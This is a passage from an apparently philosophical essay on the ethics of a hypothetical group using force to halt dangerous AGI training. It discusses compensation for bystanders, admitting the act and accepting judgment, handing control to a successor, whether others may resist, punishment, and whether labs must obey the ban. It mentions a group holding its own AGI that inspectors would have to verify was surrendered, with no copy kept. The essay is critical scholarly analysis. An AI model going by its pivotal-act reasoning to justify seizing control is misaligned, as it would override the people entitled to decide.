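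The drafters seem to recognise this, because the article bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter as well as on members' consent. Every state has that right, whether or not it has signed the agreement. But Article 51 refers to armed attacks, and a training run isn't one, so Norway would have to defend a very broad reading. The drafters also cite precedents, including Israel's and America's air strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The Security Council authorised neither, and these strikes are better evidence of how states will act than of what international law allows.

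If New Zealand's project were about to cause a catastrophe, stopping it could still be permissible under the ordinary tests of necessity and proportionality. Norway would then have the same kind of justification as the group. Norway could stop the dangerous run, but it couldn't require New Zealand to accept inspectors in its other laboratories or to follow the coalition's next change to the limits. The draft agreement gives non-members good reasons to join, since members may buy AI chips and keep using them under supervision. If New Zealand accepted that offer, it would have a duty to obey the limits. If it declined, it would have no such duty, even though the offer was good.

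## What the actor owes afterwards and how others may respond

Suppose Norway is right to stop a dangerous project in New Zealand, but a hospital that shared the project's computers has to cancel a week of operations. The patients are not to blame, and they can reasonably ask who will pay. The group in the running example would face the same question from patients all over the world. Other people would want to know what the group did, when it will leave, and whether they may resist it or imprison its members.

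### Who pays for the damage

In 1978, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the example of a backpacker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard, stays for three days, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think that he did nothing wrong but should still pay for what he used. Feinberg explained this with a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson. People *infringe* a right whenever they do what it forbids, but they *violate* it only if doing so is wrong. The backpacker infringed the owner's rights, and he would violate them if he refused to pay.

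Philosophers often cite a real case in support. In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a violent storm began. The crew couldn't get a tug, so they kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced the ropes as they broke. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, the Supreme Court of Minnesota (1910) found that the crew had shown good judgment, but it made the ship's owner pay for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock's expense. Judge Lewis, dissenting, thought the damage was an accident. The majority's reasoning implied that the owner would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held, and he saw no reason why replacing them with stronger ones should change that.

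Christie (2006) argues in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* that philosophers have read far too much into *Vincent*, because the crew was saving property and nobody's life was in danger. When people have destroyed property to save lives, courts have generally refused compensation. In *Mouse's Case* (1609), a passenger on a Thames ferry threw another man's goods overboard to keep the boat from sinking, and the court held that he owed nothing. If a storm had caused the danger, everyone bore their own loss, but if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the owner of the goods could claim from him.

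If Christie is right, the group owes the hospitals nothing for their computers. But the hospitals could pursue the AI companies, which are in the position of the ferryman if their reckless training runs made the stop necessary. Christie's view is less favorable to the group where patients died, because he denies that a private person may ever intentionally kill an innocent person to save a greater number. He also rejects the usual verdict that a passer-by may divert the trolley.

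Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, also doubts that a justified rescuer has to pay, but he thinks somebody should. His *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* describes a passer-by who finds a stranger in a diabetic coma, breaks into a nearby house and takes some insulin. McMahan thinks the diabetic should repay the owner, because he benefited and will still be far better off after paying. The diabetic was unconscious throughout and infringed nobody's rights, so a duty to pay doesn't show that the person who owes it infringed a right. Ideally, McMahan thinks, everyone would contribute to a fund according to their means, so that each person pays very little.

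A stop that lowered the risk of extinction would have benefited nearly everyone alive. If it cost hospitals and other bystanders $1 trillion (another invented number), an equal share would be $125 per person, and poor people would owe much less if contributions rose with income. The group couldn't collect this money, because it has no power to tax, but governments could. Some taxpayers would object that they never asked for the benefit. That objection is good against a bill from the group, but weaker against a claim from a patient who lost her treatment for their sake.

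McMahan makes two exceptions. A rescuer may owe compensation if his own earlier wrongdoing created the emergency. This could apply to a project that worsened the race to AGI by joining it. Some people also have a professional duty to bear the burdens of their own actions, as soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians. A private group has no such duty, so a government that used its own forces to stop AGI development might owe more than the group would.

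A company that lost a dangerous run has no claim to compensation, since it had forfeited its right not to be interfered with in that way. The university with the flood model has a stronger complaint than the hospitals. The group did wrong when it stopped a run that everyone knew was harmless, and paying for the lost work wouldn't make it right to do it again.

### Admitting the act and accepting judgment

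The group shouldn't decide for itself whether it was justified. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross proposes a way to handle the same problem with government officials. Under his proposal, officials who face a disaster that the law doesn't allow them to prevent may break the law, as long as they openly admit what they did. The public then decides whether to punish them or to ratify the act, for example by re-electing or pardoning them. Because officials can't know the public's decision in advance, Gross hopes they will act only if they are confident enough to risk their careers or their freedom.

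Courts have usually preferred to stretch the law to fit the emergency. In 1934 the US Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota law that gave relief to people who couldn't pay their mortgages. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power", but that it may be an occasion to use a power that already exists. Gross worries about what happens to ordinary law when judges and legislators keep adapting it in this way. Hughes's principle wouldn't help the group anyway, because the group never had any public power to use in an emergency.

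Under Gross's model, the group would have to publish what it did, whom it harmed and what evidence it had. The evidence matters most, because outsiders can only judge a danger that never materialised by checking the group's reasons for believing in it.

The model was made for officials who answer to a particular public, but the group's act affected the whole world. Canada's parliament could forgive the offence against Canada but not the one against Brazil. *Legality and Morality in International Law*, a 2019 law journal comment, applies the model to emergency action between states. It considers whether international law should make room for every such action or admit that some are unlawful so that the rules stay clear. Simma had similar reasons for wanting NATO's threats over Kosovo to remain a rare exception.

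Even if every country ratified the stop, the group would gain no right to rule. A woman may thank her neighbour for breaking her window to put out a fire, but her thanks don't entitle him to a key to her house. The same limit applied to Abraham Lincoln at the start of the American Civil War. In April 1861 he called Congress to meet on 4 July. In the meantime he blockaded Southern ports, enlarged the army and navy beyond the limits Congress had set, and authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. Congress then approved his military orders retroactively. That approval gave him no general power to raise armies, and Congress dealt with habeas corpus in a separate statute in 1863.

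Gross himself writes that Lincoln's actions left Congress "no real choice but to ratify them", which is the critics' main worry about ratification. A parliament that voted on the stop in the second year of the ban would know that the group could stop any computer in the country and that undoing the ban might restart the race, so its approval would mean very little. The vote would mean more after the group had given up control, when parliament could vote no and put the group's members on trial.

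Critics also doubt that officials will confess. After 2001, the public learned about secret American detention and surveillance programmes mainly from the press. In a later essay, *Extra-Legality and the Ethic of Political Responsibility*, Gross acknowledges the charge that his model embraces lawlessness. His answer depends on officials openly admitting what they did, so the model offers no defence to a group that hides its actions.

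In 1973 the political theorist Michael Walzer gave a different reason for holding such people to account. He imagines a politician who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the man may know where bombs are hidden in a city. Walzer thinks the politician may be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious wrong. He calls this the problem of dirty hands and thinks a good politician will feel the guilt.

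Many philosophers find this contradictory, since nobody can be guilty of doing what they ought to do. Thomson's distinction resolves part of the puzzle. If the group's stop was justified but a patient died because it cut off her treatment, the group infringed her right without acting wrongly, and its members would be callous to feel nothing about her death. Their remorse does nothing for her family, though. Walzer admired the revolutionaries in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who accept execution as the punishment for killing. He also saw that politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state seldom face anyone able to punish them, and the same is true of the group while it stays in control.

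### Handing over the larger choices

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks that somebody will probably have to carry out a pivotal act, because no competent worldwide effort exists to manage the arrival of AGI. He also thinks it would be terrible if the people who did so went on to decide what the future should look like. He argues that moral progress is real, and that it would have been a tragedy if the ancient Romans had been able to fix their values for all time. He therefore thinks a group that ends the danger should make no lasting decisions while it is still under time pressure, and should then pass the larger choices to a process that lets people keep learning and changing their minds. In his view, an immediate worldwide vote on everything would be unworkable and would lock in the opinions of people alive now.

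Soares is fairly optimistic that such a group would hand over control. He thinks anyone who could align an AGI well enough to end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and would see that locking in today's morals would be a mistake even by their own standards. He also says that every serious alignment researcher he knows of wants to avoid shaping the future personally. This is weak evidence, because these researchers formed their intentions before they had power over anyone, and solving a technical problem doesn't show that a person will give up control.

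Even a sincere group can't avoid shaping the future, because someone has to choose the successor in any handover. If the group hands control to the UN General Assembly, Nauru, with about 12,000 people, will have the same vote as India. Voting by population would give India more than 100,000 times Nauru's weight. The Security Council would give five governments a veto. The group would know roughly what each body was likely to decide, so choosing among them would partly mean choosing policy. Keeping the future open is a moral choice too, since people who are free to decide anything may decide to allow torture.

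Soares could reply that someone who calls an election chooses the voting system without choosing the winner. The reply works if the group leaves most of the choice to others. The group could let governments negotiate the successor and insist only that later generations be able to change it. It would then have to accept a successor whose policies it disliked. It could still stop a dangerous run, as anyone else could, but it couldn't take back control just because the new body allowed more research than the group would have.

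A promise to leave is easy to make and hard to check, so a credible handover would need at least these parts:

- The group sets a date on which its control ends unless outsiders renew it. The UN mission in Kosovo, which continued by default, had the opposite arrangement.
- Outsiders whom the group can't dismiss verify that it has left. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and told the world about them in 1993, after taking them apart. International inspectors then had to work out from records and remaining material whether it had kept anything. The group would make verification easier by admitting inspectors before it dismantled anything.
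- The group surrenders whatever it used to control others. This is hardest if it relied on its own AGI, because an AI model is a file that somebody can copy, and the inspectors would have to satisfy themselves that no copy remained.

Publishing the group's methods could help somebody else take control, so the group may have to show some of them only to the inspectors. Its members will keep what they know after a handover, but the handover can still make it difficult for them to return to power unnoticed.

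### Resisting a justified act

Someone who stands to lose from the stop may try to prevent it. McMahan discusses a similar problem in war. Five airmen are about to bomb a military target, which is the only way to save 100 civilians. The explosion will throw debris across a border and kill five villagers in a neutral country. The airmen have a lesser-evil justification, and everyone knows the facts. The villagers could defend themselves with an anti-aircraft weapon.

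Most people think the villagers may shoot. McMahan once agreed, and he gives a historical example that supports their intuition. In 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland after the Finns refused a territorial exchange it wanted for the defence of Leningrad. More than a million civilians later died in the siege of the city, so the Soviet fears were well founded. Almost everyone outside the Soviet Union still thought the Finns were right to fight.

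Steinhoff (2014), in *Justifying Defense against Non-Responsible Threats and Justified Aggressors*, argues that the villagers may defend themselves because the airmen are liable. The airmen are attacking people who have a right not to be attacked, and they could turn back, so they lose their own right not to be attacked. He thinks they may still fight back, because their mission remains justified. Steinhoff also argues that if the airmen must compensate their victims, they must be liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) gives a counterexample to a related argument, which infers a right to resist from a right to compensation. Homeowners can claim compensation when the state demolishes their houses to build a road, but this doesn't mean that they may stop the demolition by force.

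McMahan objects that if the airmen had lost their right not to be attacked, anyone would be permitted to shoot them down on the villagers' behalf, even the soldiers who were planning to kill the 100 civilians. In the AGI case, a company whose reckless run had made the stop necessary would be permitted to attack the group on the hospitals' behalf, which is very hard to believe.

Jonathan Quong avoids this result by arguing that the airmen keep their rights. He holds that people may give their own lives extra weight, so the villagers may kill to survive, but a stranger may not kill for them. McMahan replies that this would permit too much, since a woman running from a murderer could shake an innocent man off a narrow bridge because he was in her way. Steinhoff adds that valuing a life highly doesn't give anyone permission to kill for it. For example, a fan who cares more about a rock star's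 life than his own may not shoot an innocent man to free a place for the star in an escape boat.

McMahan now thinks, without claiming to have a decisive argument, that the villagers may not kill the airmen. But he thinks they would probably be permitted to jam the plane's bomb doors by remote control if that hurt nobody. A neutral stranger would not be permitted to, because he has no special reason to prefer five lives to a hundred. McMahan adds that if the mission would save enough people, the villagers would have to let it go ahead.

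If the earlier invented numbers are anywhere near right, the stop almost certainly saves enough people, since it averts 320 million expected deaths. A hospital may therefore protect its own computers if the dangerous runs will still end, but not if doing so would defeat the whole stop. The hospital's government may have more freedom to help it than a stranger has, because the government has special duties to its citizens. McMahan accepts that such ties can create permissions that strangers lack.

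Most bystanders to the stop are also better off than the villagers, who gain nothing from the bombing. In the example, the stop lowers an average person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by four percentage points and exposes them to a 0.1% chance of dying from its side effects, so nearly everyone has a selfish reason to accept the stop. A patient who needs a drug that the ban will delay has no such reason, and she is in much the same position as the villagers.

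None of this protects the group in the sixth year, when it refuses to let the university train its flood model. Its refusal is unjustified, so the university may train the model and keep the inspectors out, but only by proportionate means. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of disproportionate force is a woman who can avoid a slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower. Injuring an inspector to save a weather forecast would be wrong for the same reason.

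### Punishing the group

If the stop was justified, the group seems not to deserve punishment for it. But somebody has to find out whether it was justified, and the courts of the countries where people were harmed are better placed to do so than the group. A government that subsidised the dangerous runs and ignored every warning has less standing than others to condemn the group for acting. Its courts can still establish what happened, and its failures don't weaken the patients' complaints.

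A government may also want to punish a justified group to discourage imitators. The unilateralist's curse gives it a reason, because other groups that reach the same conclusion are likely to be mistaken. But deterring them this way would mean imprisoning people who did the right thing, and the group itself would have been wrong to punish honest engineers as a deterrent.

In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying cabin boy. It sentenced them to death, but the Crown reduced the sentence to six months in prison. A similar compromise for a group that used force to stop AGI would keep the law against private force intact without treating the group's members as ordinary criminals. It would also make their fate depend on a government's mercy, which they might get because they were popular.

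The prospect of prison gives the group a reason never to leave. Governments could offer amnesty in return for a verified handover and a full account of what the group did. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted amnesty for political crimes only to applicants who made a full disclosure. Victims could no longer sue those who received it. If governments gave the group the same immunity, the governments would have a strong reason to pay the hospitals and the patients' families themselves.

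### Whether to keep to the ban

People may have good reasons other than obedience to stop training large models. We can identify these reasons by asking which would remain if the group that ordered the limit disappeared. A training run would still be dangerous, and rivals might still copy it. But a laboratory that stayed below the limit only because the group ordered it to would no longer have a reason to.

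| The run | The group's decision | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Forbids it | Hold back |
| Dangerous | Licenses it by mistake | Hold back |
| Harmless, but rivals would follow with dangerous runs | Forbids it | Hold back while the rivals do |
| Harmless, and everyone knows it | Forbids it | Go ahead if it wishes |

The company in the second row can't use its licence as an excuse. If the group has no power to make a harmless run wrong, it can't make a dangerous one right either. The licence might be evidence that the run was safe, but a company that knew the run was dangerous can't rely on it.

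Even if outsiders ought not to attack the group, it doesn't follow that laboratories ought to obey it. Van der Vossen (2012), in *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy*, shows why this doesn't follow even for a legitimate state. He imagines a decent democracy that forbids women by law to read romantic novels. Other states still have a duty not to interfere by force, but Julie, who lives there, has no duty to stop reading, because the state has exceeded its authority. The group has far less authority than that state. Other governments may have to leave it alone for a time, if bringing it down suddenly would restart the race, but the university could still train its flood model without doing wrong.

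The university would still be wise to publish its plans, because anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe might reasonably stop a secret run.
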